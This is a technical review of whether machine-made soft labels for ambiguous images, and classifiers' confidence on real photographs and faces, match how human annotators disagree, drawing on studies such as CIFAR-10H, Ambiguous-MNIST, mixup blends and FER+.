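Collins and colleagues tested artificial softening on CIFAR-10 photographs. They changed the labels of 900 of their 7,000 training images and measured cross-entropy against the human votes in CIFAR-10H. Hard labels gave 2.03 and CIFAR-10H soft labels gave 1.33. Uniform labels, which contain no information about the image, gave 1.60, which is about 60% of the improvement from hard labels to CIFAR-10H soft labels.

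Label smoothing did even better, with a cross-entropy of 1.37. The best human result was 1.28, from a version of the training that used one annotator's soft label at a time. Smoothing also beat the human labels on calibration and on robustness to small adversarial changes in the image. When the test used CIFAR-10S labels, however, networks trained on CIFAR-10S were better calibrated than those trained with smoothing, and networks trained on either human set were more robust. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the team smoothed all 7,000 labels but had human soft labels for only 900. Still, some of the benefit of soft labels on the digits probably comes from softening labels in general. Smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every label, so a better test of human uncertainty is whether a network becomes less confident about the images that people find ambiguous.

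### Dataset cartography

Pavlovic and colleagues looked for this using dataset cartography, the method they had also used to choose the images. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced it for text. After each pass through the training data, the researcher records the probability pᵢ⁽ᵉ⁾ that the model gives to the assigned label of item i. Over E passes, the item's confidence is the average of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation:

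μᵢ = (1/E) Σ pᵢ⁽ᵉ⁾

σᵢ = √[(1/E) Σ (pᵢ⁽ᵉ⁾ − μᵢ)²]

Suppose a digit is labelled 4, and a network gives that label probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.6 over five passes. The confidence is the mean, 0.6, and the variability is the standard deviation, 0.2. Confidence always refers to the assigned label, even when the network gives another class a higher probability. If the network gives 9 a probability of 0.95 on every pass, the confidence for this digit is at most 0.05.

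Hard items, which have low confidence and low variability, often have wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues used confidence to flag suspicious items in two text datasets. Two of the researchers then relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged items from each dataset without seeing the original labels. In one dataset, 67% of the flagged items were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the unflagged items. In the other, the figures were 76% and 4%. Confidence also tracked agreement among human annotators, even though the model was trained only on their majority labels. Variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known.

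For the digits, Pavlovic and colleagues trained networks for 40 passes and mapped the last five, combining all six seeds. By then, the networks trained on human labels had almost stopped changing, so their variability mainly reflects differences between seeds. This variability was lower with soft labels than with majority labels. A few images the team examined suggest that the seeds differed most on digits with more than one reasonable reading, and less on images with obvious annotator mistakes or very poor quality.

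The table shows LeNet's average confidence on Ambiguous-MNIST and the rank correlation between its confidence and the annotators' mean uncertainty. A strongly negative correlation means the network was less confident about the images people were less sure of.

| Trained on | Confidence, unanimous images | Confidence, varied images | Correlation with human uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic labels | 0.84 | 0.82 | −0.08 |
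| Human majority labels | 0.92 | 0.73 | −0.44 |
| Human soft labels | 0.89 | 0.61 | −0.67 |

Changing the network or the uncertainty score makes little difference. For the network with two hidden layers, the correlations with the share of unsure annotators are −0.10, −0.38 and −0.72.

With human soft labels, average confidence was 0.28 lower on varied images than on unanimous ones, but the difference was only 0.02 with synthetic labels. No varied image was in the hard region of the synthetic map, so LeNet could fit the synthetic labels for all of these images reasonably well, including labels that people rejected.

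This limits how well cartography can find bad synthetic labels. People tend to label similar ambiguous images differently, which keeps a network from becoming confident about them. A classifier usually gives similar images similar labels, so another network can learn its mistakes as easily as its correct answers. The audit supports this explanation. People had changed the top class of at least 22% of the images cartography classed as easy.

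Synthetic data does not always look easy on such a map. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) compares human-made datasets with ones whose texts and labels were both written by language models. Most of the synthetic datasets for sentiment and emotion were easier to learn than the human ones, and the emotion data from the largest model had no hard examples. But the same model's data for grammatical structure had no easy region, probably because the model made so many errors.

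The synthetic training data was easy, but models trained on the full synthetic datasets were right only 38–43% of the time on human-labelled sentiment data, compared with 58% for a model trained on human data. The human-trained model again had the advantage of being tested on data from the same source as its training data.

### What the correlations can establish

The difference between −0.08 and −0.67 is only indirect evidence about the labels, and part of it is built into the method. The −0.67 is mainly evidence that LeNet learned its labels. A network that fits its soft labels perfectly gives each image's top class the probability in the label. For human soft labels, that probability depends on how uncertain the annotators were. The entropy of these labels has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the annotators' mean uncertainty, so a network that learned them well was almost bound to show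 a strong correlation too.

The majority labels are a fairer comparison because they contain no uncertainty, yet the network trained on them still reached −0.44. It probably had trouble fitting the images on which people disagreed, as in the text datasets. The network trained on synthetic labels reached only −0.08, even though its labels were soft. This is good evidence that the uncertainty in those labels is largely unrelated to people's uncertainty.

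The correlation may still understate the quality of the labels. Most of the images chosen for relabelling were ones whose synthetic labels a network had already learned with high confidence, so confidence varied little among them, which can weaken a correlation. The relationship could be stronger across the whole of Ambiguous-MNIST, which contains a wider range of images. The network trained on synthetic labels, unlike the other two, was also still changing at the end of training, so its confidence is a less stable measure of what it had learned.

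The synthetic and human labels could be compared directly, without training a network, by computing the entropy of each image's synthetic label and of its human soft label, then the rank correlation between them. Pavlovic and colleagues do not report this ranking test. They correlate the entropy of the human labels with response times and "unsure" answers, but leave out the entropy of the synthetic labels. Their published dataset contains both labels for every image, so the calculation would be easy. Until someone does it, the claim that these synthetic labels rank images differently than people do rests mainly on how networks behave during training.

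### The CIFAR-S check

The team repeated the mapping on photographs to see whether the results held beyond digits. They used the CIFAR-10S labels, which the paper calls CIFAR-S, and four networks: one with two hidden layers, one similar to LeNet, a ResNet and a vision transformer. They trained each on either the full human soft labels or only their top classes.

The results were similar to those for the digits. With soft labels, confidence varied less between seeds, and the images were arranged on the maps by human uncertainty. Images with low-entropy labels had high confidence and those with high-entropy labels had low confidence, with low variability in both groups. This arrangement was much less visible with hard labels.

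The high-entropy photographs therefore ended up in the region that Swayamdipta and colleagues associate with labelling errors. With soft labels, however, low and stable confidence can be correct. If a label is split evenly between cat and dog, a network that learns it perfectly has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0. Anyone using cartography to clean a soft-labelled dataset could discard such images by mistake.

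The evidence from CIFAR-S is weaker than the evidence from the digits. The paper describes the maps without reporting correlations and calls the results initial. CIFAR-S also has no synthetic labels, so the check compares only human soft labels with hard versions of the same labels.

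## Do people see other machine-made ambiguous images as intended?

The audit by Pavlovic and colleagues covers one dataset, and other ways of making images or labels might match people's judgements better. Researchers have also shown people blended photographs, pictures partway between a duck and a rabbit, and digits that a program made to fall on the border between two classes. People's answers come fairly close to what the designers intended when averaged over many images, but the synthetic labels are much less reliable for single images.

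### Blended photographs

Mixup overlays two images and uses the mixing ratio as the label. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins and colleagues tested whether people see that ratio in blends of CIFAR-10 photographs.

In the first task, the team showed 70 people 11 blends of two pictures, in steps of 0.1, and told them which two classes the pictures came from. It then asked which blend 100 other crowdworkers would probably see as a 50/50 mixture. Of the 70, 45 stepped through the blends in order with the keyboard. The other 25 saw all 11 at once in shuffled order, so they couldn't find the midpoint by counting.

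For the typical pair, the average choice was close to the true midpoint. But for 101 of the 249 pairs, the choices in at least one version of the task were off by 0.15 or more. Only nine pairs were that far off in every version. Noise probably explains many of the 101, because each pair received only about eight judgements, split across the versions, and people who saw a pair twice typically moved their choice by a full step.

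In the second task, 81 people judged 2,070 blends made at ratios of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. They again knew the two classes, and set one slider for the mixture and another for their confidence. The median estimate was about right for even blends. Across all ratios, the estimates followed an S-shaped curve, changing fastest near the middle, whereas mixup's labels follow a straight line.

Participants' judgements of single images sometimes differed sharply from the intended blend. They judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 0.99 bird and 0.01 cat, and an even blend of a car and a bird to be 0.87 car and 0.13 bird. They judged a blend of 0.25 dog and 0.75 aeroplane to be almost even, at 0.42/0.58. These figures are imprecise because each image had only two or three judges. But when people saw an image a second time, their estimate typically moved by only 0.03, so careless use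 of the slider is unlikely to explain a jump from 0.5 to 0.99. One picture in a blend can hide the other, for instance if a bright bird covers the place where the cat's face would be.

People's average confidence fell from 0.79 for the most uneven blends to 0.72 at 0.25/0.75 and 0.63 for even ones. The entropy of a mixup label rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats over the same range, so on average the label's uncertainty increases as people's confidence falls. But people were also markedly less sure about blends of two photographs that had divided the CIFAR-10H annotators than about blends of two clear ones. A mixup label doesn't reflect this difference, because it is calculated as if both originals were certain.

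### What knowing the classes hides

Participants knew the two classes, so they could search for a faint cat that they might otherwise have missed, and they had no way to report seeing a frog. They were also estimating how someone had made the image rather than saying what they saw in it. A person can judge a picture to be 70% bird and 30% cat without doubting what it shows.

People recovered the midpoint, but this only weakly supports mixup's labels because they had help that an ordinary annotator would not get. The large errors on single images are stronger evidence against the labels, because they occurred despite that help.

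A small follow-up gave annotators less help. Eight people used the CIFAR-10S form to label 100 blends, two people per image, knowing that the pictures were blends but not which classes were in them. On average, 38.3% of the probability in their labels went to classes that were in neither original. Some of that 38.3% came from the form, which spreads a little probability over every class that the annotator hasn't ruled out. Still, a mixup label gives these classes a probability of exactly zero, which makes its KL divergence from such a human label infinite.

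The probability people gave to the two true classes did correlate with the mixing ratio, at 0.52, so the ratio gives some indication of what people see. But with eight participants, both figures are only first estimates.

### Does relabelling the blends help a model?

Collins and colleagues then trained two kinds of network on 7,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs plus the 2,070 blends, changing only the labels on the blends. They tested the networks against the human votes in CIFAR-10H. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

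| Labels on the blends | Cross-entropy against human votes | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No blends in training | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| Equal probability for all ten classes | 2.16 | 0.25 |
| Mixing ratio | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| People's estimate of the ratio | 1.78 | 0.24 |
| People's estimate, softened by their confidence | 1.48 | 0.19 |

Replacing the mixing ratio with people's estimates did not help and may have made the networks slightly worse, though the 95% confidence intervals for 1.65 and 1.78 overlap. Averages of two or three people's estimates are noisy, and that noise could cancel out any benefit from using labels closer to what people see.

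Adding confidence made a clearer difference. The team moved each label towards equal probability for all ten classes, more than four times as far at a confidence of 0.63 as at 0.79. This could have helped by giving the network information about which blends are hard to read, or by making the labels softer overall, as with the label smoothing that did so well in the earlier CIFAR-10S experiments. Smoothing the mixing-ratio labels by a fixed amount would separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include it.

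The advantage of human labels also didn't carry over to standard mixup, which creates new blends throughout training. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to the human estimates for each pair of classes and used it to correct every label. Cross-entropy was 1.16 with the correction and 1.15 without it, and calibration error was 0.10 in both cases. The curves left out confidence, the part of the human labels that had helped. Mixup's mismatch with human perception therefore seems to matter little if someone only wants a better classifier, but it does matter if they treat the labels as a record of how people see the images.

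### Between a duck and a rabbit

Pixel blending produces pictures that nobody would mistake for a photograph of one animal. Newer generators can blend the ideas instead. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. A text prompt, converted into a list of numbers, steers each step. The team mixed the numbers for "a duck" with those for "a rabbit":

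prompt = (1 − α) × duck + α × rabbit

At α = 0.5, the target is halfway between the two words, and the model often draws one animal that could be either. The team made 300 images, with α between 0.3 and 0.7 and six settings for how strongly the prompt steers the picture. Twenty people saw every image for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit"; the team excluded one of them for unrealistic answers. The team also ran eight standard image classifiers on the same images and rescaled each one's duck and rabbit probabilities to sum to 1.

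The answers of people and classifiers both fit an S-shaped curve:

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀)))

Here α₀ is the blend at which half of the answers are "rabbit", and β sets how abruptly the answers change. The full version also allows for occasional slips. For people, α₀ was between 0.47 and 0.49 depending on the steering setting, close to the intended midpoint. For the classifiers it was between 0.36 and 0.46, so they switched to "rabbit" while the prompt was still mostly duck. Most of them also switched more abruptly than people did.

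These curves show that both kinds of synthetic label can badly misrepresent how much people disagree. At a middle steering setting, the fitted curve for people gives about 60% "rabbit" for an even blend and more than 90% for a blend that is 60% rabbit. Using the mixing ratio as the label would greatly overstate disagreement about the second image. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, gives the even blend a rabbit probability of about 0.9, which understates disagreement about that image. These values are rough because several of the published slopes fall outside their own confidence intervals, but steeper or shallower curves within those intervals lead to the same conclusion.

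Part of the classifiers' shift may come from their list of classes. They have three classes for rabbits and hares but only two for ducks, the drake and the red-breasted merganser, so another kind of duck may get little probability. A second experiment, with 20 other people and blends of an elephant and a rabbit, fits this explanation. The classifiers' two elephant classes cover African and Indian elephants, and their errors were smaller than with ducks, although people's switching point was again closer to the middle than theirs. Any labelling project that rescales a classifier's probabilities in this way would have a problem if the available classes didn't match the pictures.

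Hu and colleagues offered only two answers, so their experiment, like the main mixup tasks, could not reveal a third interpretation. Their curves also average over ten different images at each combination of blend and steering strength. If everyone called one even blend a duck and another a rabbit, the average would be exactly at the midpoint, although neither image is ambiguous. The results support using α to build a set of images that is balanced overall, but they give weaker support for using it to label a single image, even after correction with a curve.

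### Digits on a classifier's border

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* uses a diffusion model trained on MNIST to generate digits, steering the image at each step towards the boundary between two classes. Under uncertainty guidance, the image had to leave a single classifier uncertain between two digits, such as a 3 and a 7. Under controversial guidance, one classifier had to be confident that the image was a 3 and another equally confident that it was a 7. The study used five classifiers, ranging from logistic regression to a vision transformer.

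Images like these can easily turn into meaningless smears. To prevent this, the team asked people whether each of about 20,000 generated images was a digit at all. They trained a network to predict the answers, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with those answers. They used this network to guide the generation of the final images and discarded any that scored 0.5 or lower.

In the main experiment, which produced the variMNIST dataset, 246 people gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, or about six per image. People disagreed about roughly half of the images and were unanimous or nearly unanimous about the rest. For close to 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two digits the image was meant to resemble, though often nearly all of those answers were the same digit.

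The team counted an image as a success if the two intended digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. With six answers, a 5–1 split is enough. Even by this generous standard, success depended heavily on the pair of digits. More than 35% of the images succeeded for 4–9, 1–7 and 1–2, but fewer than 3% did for 1–8, 2–9 and 7–8. Some pairs have no natural halfway form, but an image can still leave a classifier undecided between the two digits.

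Slips could account for part of the disagreement. Participants stayed in the data if they got at least 70% of the obvious check digits right, a lenient threshold. If people mislabelled clear digits 10% of the time, 47% of clear images would have at least one wrong answer among six. But two results suggest that much of the disagreement is real. People took longer over images with higher entropy (a rank correlation of 0.55). A network could also learn to predict which new images people would disagree on, which would be impossible if the disagreement came only from random slips.

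The forced choice is a separate problem. Everyone had to name a digit from 0 to 9, but an image could enter the experiment even if the filter predicted that only slightly more than half of people would call it a digit. Some high-entropy images may therefore be hard to read as any digit. The roughly 20% of images on which people's answers did not match the intended pair probably include many of these, along with some that people read clearly as a third digit.

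### Why a correlation of 0.08 is compatible with real disagreement

Many of these images divided people, but the classifiers' entropy did not necessarily identify which ones. For VGG, one of the five classifiers, the rank correlation between its entropy and the entropy of people's answers was only 0.08. After the team trained VGG further on a mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and variMNIST images labelled with people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74 on variMNIST images held back from this training.

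Of the four tests, the first finding concerns the amount of disagreement in the whole collection, and the second concerns ranking. A generator can produce a collection with many ambiguous images even if the classifier's entropy ranks the images in nearly random order.

The team's selection rules also lower the correlation. An uncertainty-guided image was accepted only if the classifier that guided it gave each of its top two digits a probability above 0.4, which means an entropy of at least 0.67 nats. A controversial image was accepted only if both classifiers gave their chosen digit more than 0.9, which keeps each one's entropy below 0.55. VGG helped to make about 30% of the images, so these rules largely determined its entropy on them. It was high on the 1,996 images that VGG guided alone and low on the 3,987 for which it was paired with another classifier. Controversial images divided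 people more often than uncertainty-guided ones, so on this part of the dataset, VGG's entropy probably tended to be lower where people disagreed more.

The 0.08 is therefore a poor estimate of how well VGG's entropy would track human doubt on ordinary handwriting. It does illustrate a problem with the common practice of selecting images by a classifier's entropy and then using the same entropy to measure human doubt. Ambiguous-MNIST was built in a similar way.

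The rise to 0.74 is good evidence that the network had lacked human answers, since its design stayed the same. Entropies based on six answers are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall short of 1. However, the held-back images came from the same generator as the training images, so we can't tell from this result how the network would do on ambiguous digits made in another way. The team reports similar results for photograph-like images in nine broad classes, where frog and turtle was among the pairs that divided people most often. Training on people's answers improved the prediction of those answers by about 4 percentage points for these images, compared with about 20 for digits.

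Some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. After the team adjusted the digit model to each participant, it predicted that person's answers better for 241 of the 246 participants, by about 5 points on average. The team also had 18 people label about 500 digits each, then used their answers to generate new images meant to look like one digit to one member of a pair and a different digit to the other. When the partners did split between the two intended digits, each saw the predicted digit about 12 percentage points more often than with the original images. So a label of 0.6/0.4 can partly reflect who answered, and a different group might produce a different split.

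Other researchers have found that people often still accept images on a classifier's decision boundary as examples of the original class. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), two assessors judged whether generated images that had changed a classifier's answer were still valid examples of their original class. At the best setting, they accepted 80% of the MNIST cases. This is a limited test of ambiguity, because a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is also a valid 4. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), 364 people answered a broader question by naming the class they saw or marking the image as invalid. But only two people assessed each image, which is enough to catch many unreadable images and far too few to estimate how a larger group would divide.

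### Which set of ambiguous digits is better?

No panel of outside participants has judged the AmbiGuess digits, and the two groups of researchers who compared them with Ambiguous-MNIST disagreed. Weiss and colleagues preferred their own AmbiGuess digits, while Pavlovic and colleagues decided not to use them in the audit.

The main evidence for AmbiGuess comes from four neural networks of different designs. Weiss and colleagues trained them on ordinary digits together with one of the two ambiguous sets, then tested them on new images from the same set. The table gives the averages.

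| Measure | AmbiGuess | Ambiguous-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| The network's first choice is correct | 53% | 72% |
| The correct digit is among its first two choices | 98% | 91% |
| Average entropy of its output, in nats | 1.22 | 0.88 |

The researchers think real ambiguity should produce this pattern, since the networks narrow the answer to two digits and then have to guess. However, the labels alone could produce much of it. AmbiGuess test labels are always split fairly evenly between two digits, so a network has little basis for choosing between them. They also never include a third digit, while Ambiguous-MNIST labels can, so it is easier to include the correct AmbiGuess digit in two guesses.

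Weiss and colleagues also looked through 300 randomly chosen AmbiGuess digits and considered only a few clearly unambiguous or invalid. One of the bad examples shows why network scores can't replace human inspection. It looks like a plain 0 with a barely visible tilted line inside, but AmbiGuess gave it a high probability of being a 1. A network trained on similar images could learn that a faint line means "0 or 1" and score well on this image, although most people would just read a 0.

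Pavlovic and colleagues instead wanted digits that someone might plausibly write, ranging from easy to hard. They thought most AmbiGuess images looked like overlays of two digits. This too was the researchers' own impression, formed before any annotator had seen an image. The AmbiGuess labels also varied little, with the top probability usually around 0.55, while the Ambiguous-MNIST labels covered a much wider range.

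The two impressions conflict less than they seem to. A 3 laid over an 8 meets the first group's criterion because it is neither a clear digit nor an unreadable one, but it fails the second group's because nobody would write it. A set with consistently even labels is convenient for checking whether a program can separate clear digits from images with two possible labels, and it matters less there whether the digits look handwritten. The second group's criteria are better for learning how people's doubt varies, since an overlay may show a viewer two digits at once rather than one digit that is hard to identify. Also, if every label lies between 0.5/0.5 and 0.625/0.375, the labels vary too little to rank usefully. Telling those two extremes apart on a single image would take roughly 64 votes, if we want the difference to be twice the typical sampling error.

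Naturalness and range don't measure whether the labels are right. Ambiguous-MNIST did better on both, yet people's top digit still differed from the label's on a third of the audited images. An unnatural overlay could also have an accurate label. The audit's question format would suit a direct comparison of the two datasets. If the AmbiGuess images are mostly overlays, many people should answer "yes" to both digits, whereas a single digit shaped between a 4 and a 9 should draw more "unsure" answers.

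## On real images, are classifiers unsure where people disagree?

Most automated labelling starts from ordinary photographs, not pictures designed to be ambiguous. A classifier labels them, and its confidence is often the only sign of doubt that the project keeps. *AffectNet+* (2024) describes a collection of face photographs with soft labels, which neural networks computed because training people to produce them would have taken too much time and money. Scores like these are a usable record of human doubt only if they are more spread out on images people disagree about. If they aren't, a project that sends its least confident labels to human reviewers will send the wrong images.

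### Eight networks and two sets of votes

Singh and Pakrashi tested this with eight pretrained networks from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3). They trained the networks further on CIFAR-10 photographs and, separately, on FER+, a set of small greyscale faces. Up to ten people had sorted each face into one of eight expressions, such as sadness, fear or contempt. The table gives the rank correlations between the networks' uncertainty on the test images and the entropy of people's votes.

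| Measure of the networks' uncertainty | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.24 to 0.35 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Average entropy of all eight | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of the eight networks' top classes, counted as votes | 0.32 | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.36 means roughly that, for two images picked at random, the one with the higher network entropy is also the one people disagree on more in about 62% of cases, ignoring ties. With a correlation of 0.57, this rises to about 70%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

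Disagreement between networks added little to a single network's confidence, though Singh and Pakrashi had hoped it would reveal what that confidence misses. Counting each network's top class as a vote did worse than averaging the networks' entropies, partly because the vote-based measure is zero whenever all eight networks choose the same class, which they did on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H images.

Classifiers' uncertainty matches human disagreement better for whole classes than for single images. Networks disagreed most about the same classes as people did: deer and cats among the photographs, and contempt, disgust and fear among the faces. A project could therefore use its classifiers to identify which classes need human attention, even if they are a poor guide to which images within those classes need it.

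### When all eight networks agree

A table in the study sorts images into four groups by whether people agreed and whether eight networks did. People count as agreeing if every vote was for the same class, and the networks count as agreeing if all eight had the same top class.

| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People agree, networks agree | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People agree, networks differ | 2.6% | 5.2% |
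| People divide, networks agree | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People divide, networks differ | 13.9% | 38.5% |

Singh and Pakrashi are most concerned about the images in the third row, which an automated system would probably accept without review even though at least one person saw something else.

But the table can't show whether the networks' probabilities match people's votes. Suppose all eight networks reproduced the human soft labels perfectly. If 60% of people called a photograph a cat and 40% a dog, each network would give it 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, so all eight would have cat as the top class. Every image that divided people would then fall in the third row, which would grow from 50.4% to 64.4% on CIFAR-10H. The row shows that agreement between networks is not a reliable sign that an image is clear, but it doesn't measure how overconfident the networks are.

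Agreement between networks is weak evidence that an image is clear. On CIFAR-10H, the networks differed on 22% of the images that divided people and 7% of the others. On FER+, the figures were 54% and 19%. Because the networks differed about three times as often on divided images, Singh and Pakrashi's claim that unanimity is uninformative seems too strong. The evidence is still weak because the networks agreed on most of the CIFAR-10H images that divided people.

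### How many of these images are really ambiguous?

Probably far fewer than 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images are ambiguous. If annotators accidentally chose the wrong label 2% of the time, those slips alone could produce as many images with disagreement as the dataset contains.

The study's own figures support this. Singh and Pakrashi measure entropy on a scale where 1 is an even spread over all classes. The average human entropy on CIFAR-10H is 0.075, and they report that most of the divided images fall well below that. An image scores 0.042 if one vote in 51 differs from the rest, and 0.072 if two votes go to the same wrong class, so the typical "divided" photograph probably had one dissenter.

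The networks' accuracy on these images also suggests that people were nearly evenly split on few of them. The networks' shared answer differed from the reference label on only eight of the 5,044 photographs in the third row. If people had been nearly evenly split on hundreds of these photographs, the shared answer would probably have differed from the label more often.

Some of the dissent isn't accidental, though. People's second choices were mainly related classes, such as dog for a cat or horse for a deer, whereas random clicks would have been spread across all the classes. The third row must therefore contain some photographs that are ambiguous, but the published counts don't show how many. Repeating the table with a stricter rule, such as at least five dissenting votes, would give a much better estimate.

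The FER+ figure of 33.5% is less vulnerable to this problem. With ten votes per face and a 2% slip rate, only 18% of clear faces would get a split vote, yet people disagreed on 72% of the faces. Their disagreements were also much larger. The average entropy of a divided face was about 0.71 nats, slightly more than an even split between two expressions. For a divided CIFAR-10H photograph it was about 0.27 nats, roughly equivalent to a 92/8 split. The networks' shared answer was wrong on 103 of the 1,195 faces in the third row, or 9%.

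Singh and Pakrashi also examined the images on which the networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95. These made up 84% of CIFAR-10H and 49% of FER+, and their average human entropies were 0.057 and 0.156 respectively. They conclude that a confidence threshold does little to remove ambiguity. But the average image above the threshold was fairly clear, since 0.057 on CIFAR-10H lies between the entropies of one and two dissenting votes in 51, and 0.156 on FER+ is the entropy of one dissenting vote in ten. The overall averages imply that images below the threshold had average human entropies of about 0.17 on CIFAR-10H and 0.33 on FER+, which are about three times and twice those of the images above it.

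A threshold therefore does some sorting, but it still lets through a lot of human disagreement, because a group of images with low average disagreement can include a minority on which people are evenly divided. On CIFAR-10H, so many photographs pass that together they contain nearly two-thirds of the dataset's total human entropy.

Stray votes affect rank correlations less, since an image with one dissenter still ranks far below an evenly split one. But over a third of the CIFAR-10H photographs tie at zero entropy, and many others differ by only a vote or two, so chance determines much of their order. Even a perfect model of human perception would therefore score below 1. Nobody seems to have measured how far below for these correlations, although it would be easy to estimate by splitting each image's votes in half and correlating the entropies of the two halves.

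### Why do the faces show a stronger correlation?

Singh and Pakrashi point to the source of the training labels. The FER+ networks learned from the majority votes of several people, while the CIFAR-10 networks learned from single labels that were not decided by majority vote.

This could matter, but it is unclear how, because a majority label is still a hard label. A network could learn to be less certain from majority labels if similar faces received different ones, but it could learn the same from single annotators' labels, which if anything vary more. A difference more likely to matter is that CIFAR-10's labellers were told to leave out doubtful pictures.

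Several other differences between the datasets could also raise the correlation on FER+. Human disagreement varies much more across the faces, which makes them easier to rank. Naming an expression is also more subjective than naming an animal. The networks were less accurate on the faces, too. The two MobileNetV3 networks got about 78% of them right, against 93% and 95% of the photographs, and when nearly every image is easy for a classifier, its confidence varies little. One difference could lower the correlation: FER+ has only a fifth as many votes per image, which makes its entropies noisier. The study can't separate the effects of these differences because they all occur together.

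Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, provide a partial check on the same faces. They took DINOv2, a large vision model pretrained without labels, and fine-tuned five copies on hard labels. The average entropy of the five had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement, measured as the share of votes outside the top class. A single copy trained on the full distribution of votes had a correlation of 0.67.

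The full distributions helped hardly more than the FER+ labels, which suggests that the FER+ labels didn't help because they carried information about how people disagree. However, the comparison is between a single model and an average of five, which may hide some of the benefit of the full distributions. The training method mattered more. A technique that gives less weight to doubtful faces and relabels some of them reached only 0.44 on the same dataset.

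The FER+ faces come from an older dataset, FER, whose original labels did not come from a vote among independent annotators. A direct test would be to train the same networks once on the original labels and once on the majority votes, then compare both versions' predictions with the FER+ votes. This would change the source of the labels while keeping the images the same.

### Does another measure of uncertainty work better?

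Methods more elaborate than softmax entropy may not follow human disagreement much more closely. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet, all built on the same ResNet-50 network. It measured human disagreement by the entropy of labels from several annotators. All but one of the methods, including the ordinary classifier used as a baseline, had a rank correlation with this measure between 0.37 and 0.46. The remaining method, which specialised in detecting unfamiliar images, produced scores unrelated to human disagreement.

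This is good evidence that the choice of formula isn't the main obstacle. The human labels are an imperfect standard, because an ImageNet photograph can contain several objects, and its label can be spread over a dog and a sofa even if nobody was in doubt. Ties in the human labels also keep the best possible correlation below 1, as Mucsányi and colleagues note.

*Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2025), the earlier study that Singh and Pakrashi extend, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared six methods on CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N (another set of crowd labels for CIFAR photographs) and ImageNet-16H (deliberately noisy images in 16 classes). The best Pearson correlations were 0.24 on CIFAR-10H, 0.005 on CIFAR-N and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two scores follow a straight line, so these figures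 are not directly comparable with rank correlations.

Mendes and colleagues summarise these results as showing no clear correlation, but the correlations for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H were statistically significant, so it would be more accurate to call them weak. The zero correlation for CIFAR-N is odd. CIFAR-N has only about four to six judgements per image, and small panels weaken a correlation, but they should not eliminate it on photographs so similar to those in CIFAR-10H. Someone should reproduce the CIFAR-N result before anyone relies on it.

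In their breakdown by difficulty, the correlation between the network's uncertainty and people's was between 0 and 0.05 for every method on CIFAR-10H images that people classified correctly and the network got wrong. When a network makes a mistake that people don't, its uncertainty is evidently almost useless for predicting theirs. Adding human soft labels to the training raised the ordinary classifier's overall CIFAR-10H correlation from 0.22 to 0.34, so noisy votes can't be the only reason it started so low.

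Correcting the networks' overall overconfidence does not solve the problem. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) adjusted the confidence of three ResNets on CIFAR-10H with a single temperature, fitted once to hard labels and once to the human votes. Using the votes instead of hard labels improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. ResNet-50's score went from 0.139 to 0.136, so nearly all of its error remained even with the best possible temperature. Some of that error comes from wrong top classes, as this network was only 89% accurate. The rest must come from giving the wrong amounts of doubt to particular images, which no single temperature can fix.

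Confidence also fails to drop enough on harder material. *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition* (Wang, Li and Wang, 2026) tested four public models on video clips of faces, with ten annotator votes per clip. The models were well calibrated where annotators agreed and increasingly overconfident as disagreement grew. This finding is unusually secure because calibration against majority labels tends to understate this kind of overconfidence.

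Some results are more encouraging. *Deep learning model DeepNeo predicts neointimal tissue characterization using optical coherence tomography* describes a classifier for scans taken inside arteries that was less confident on frames where three experts disagreed. The paper supports this with illustrated examples rather than a correlation over the whole test set. The classifier was also overconfident until its developers calibrated it.

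### Do large pretrained vision models do better?

Inoshita and Ueno's 0.66 with DINOv2 is the highest correlation in these comparisons for models trained on hard labels, well above the 0.42 to 0.55 of Singh and Pakrashi's single networks on the same dataset. Larger-scale pretraining and averaging five models may both have helped. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two studies defined human disagreement differently.

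Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee that a model's uncertainty will match people's. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues showed people three images and asked which was the odd one out. They took slow responses as a sign of uncertainty and compared them with how evenly several large vision models rated the similarities among the three images. When two images came from one class and the third from another, the rank correlations were between 0.21 and 0.43, much like those of ordinary classifiers. When the images came from three very different categories, or all from the same one, the correlations were between about 0 and 0.18.

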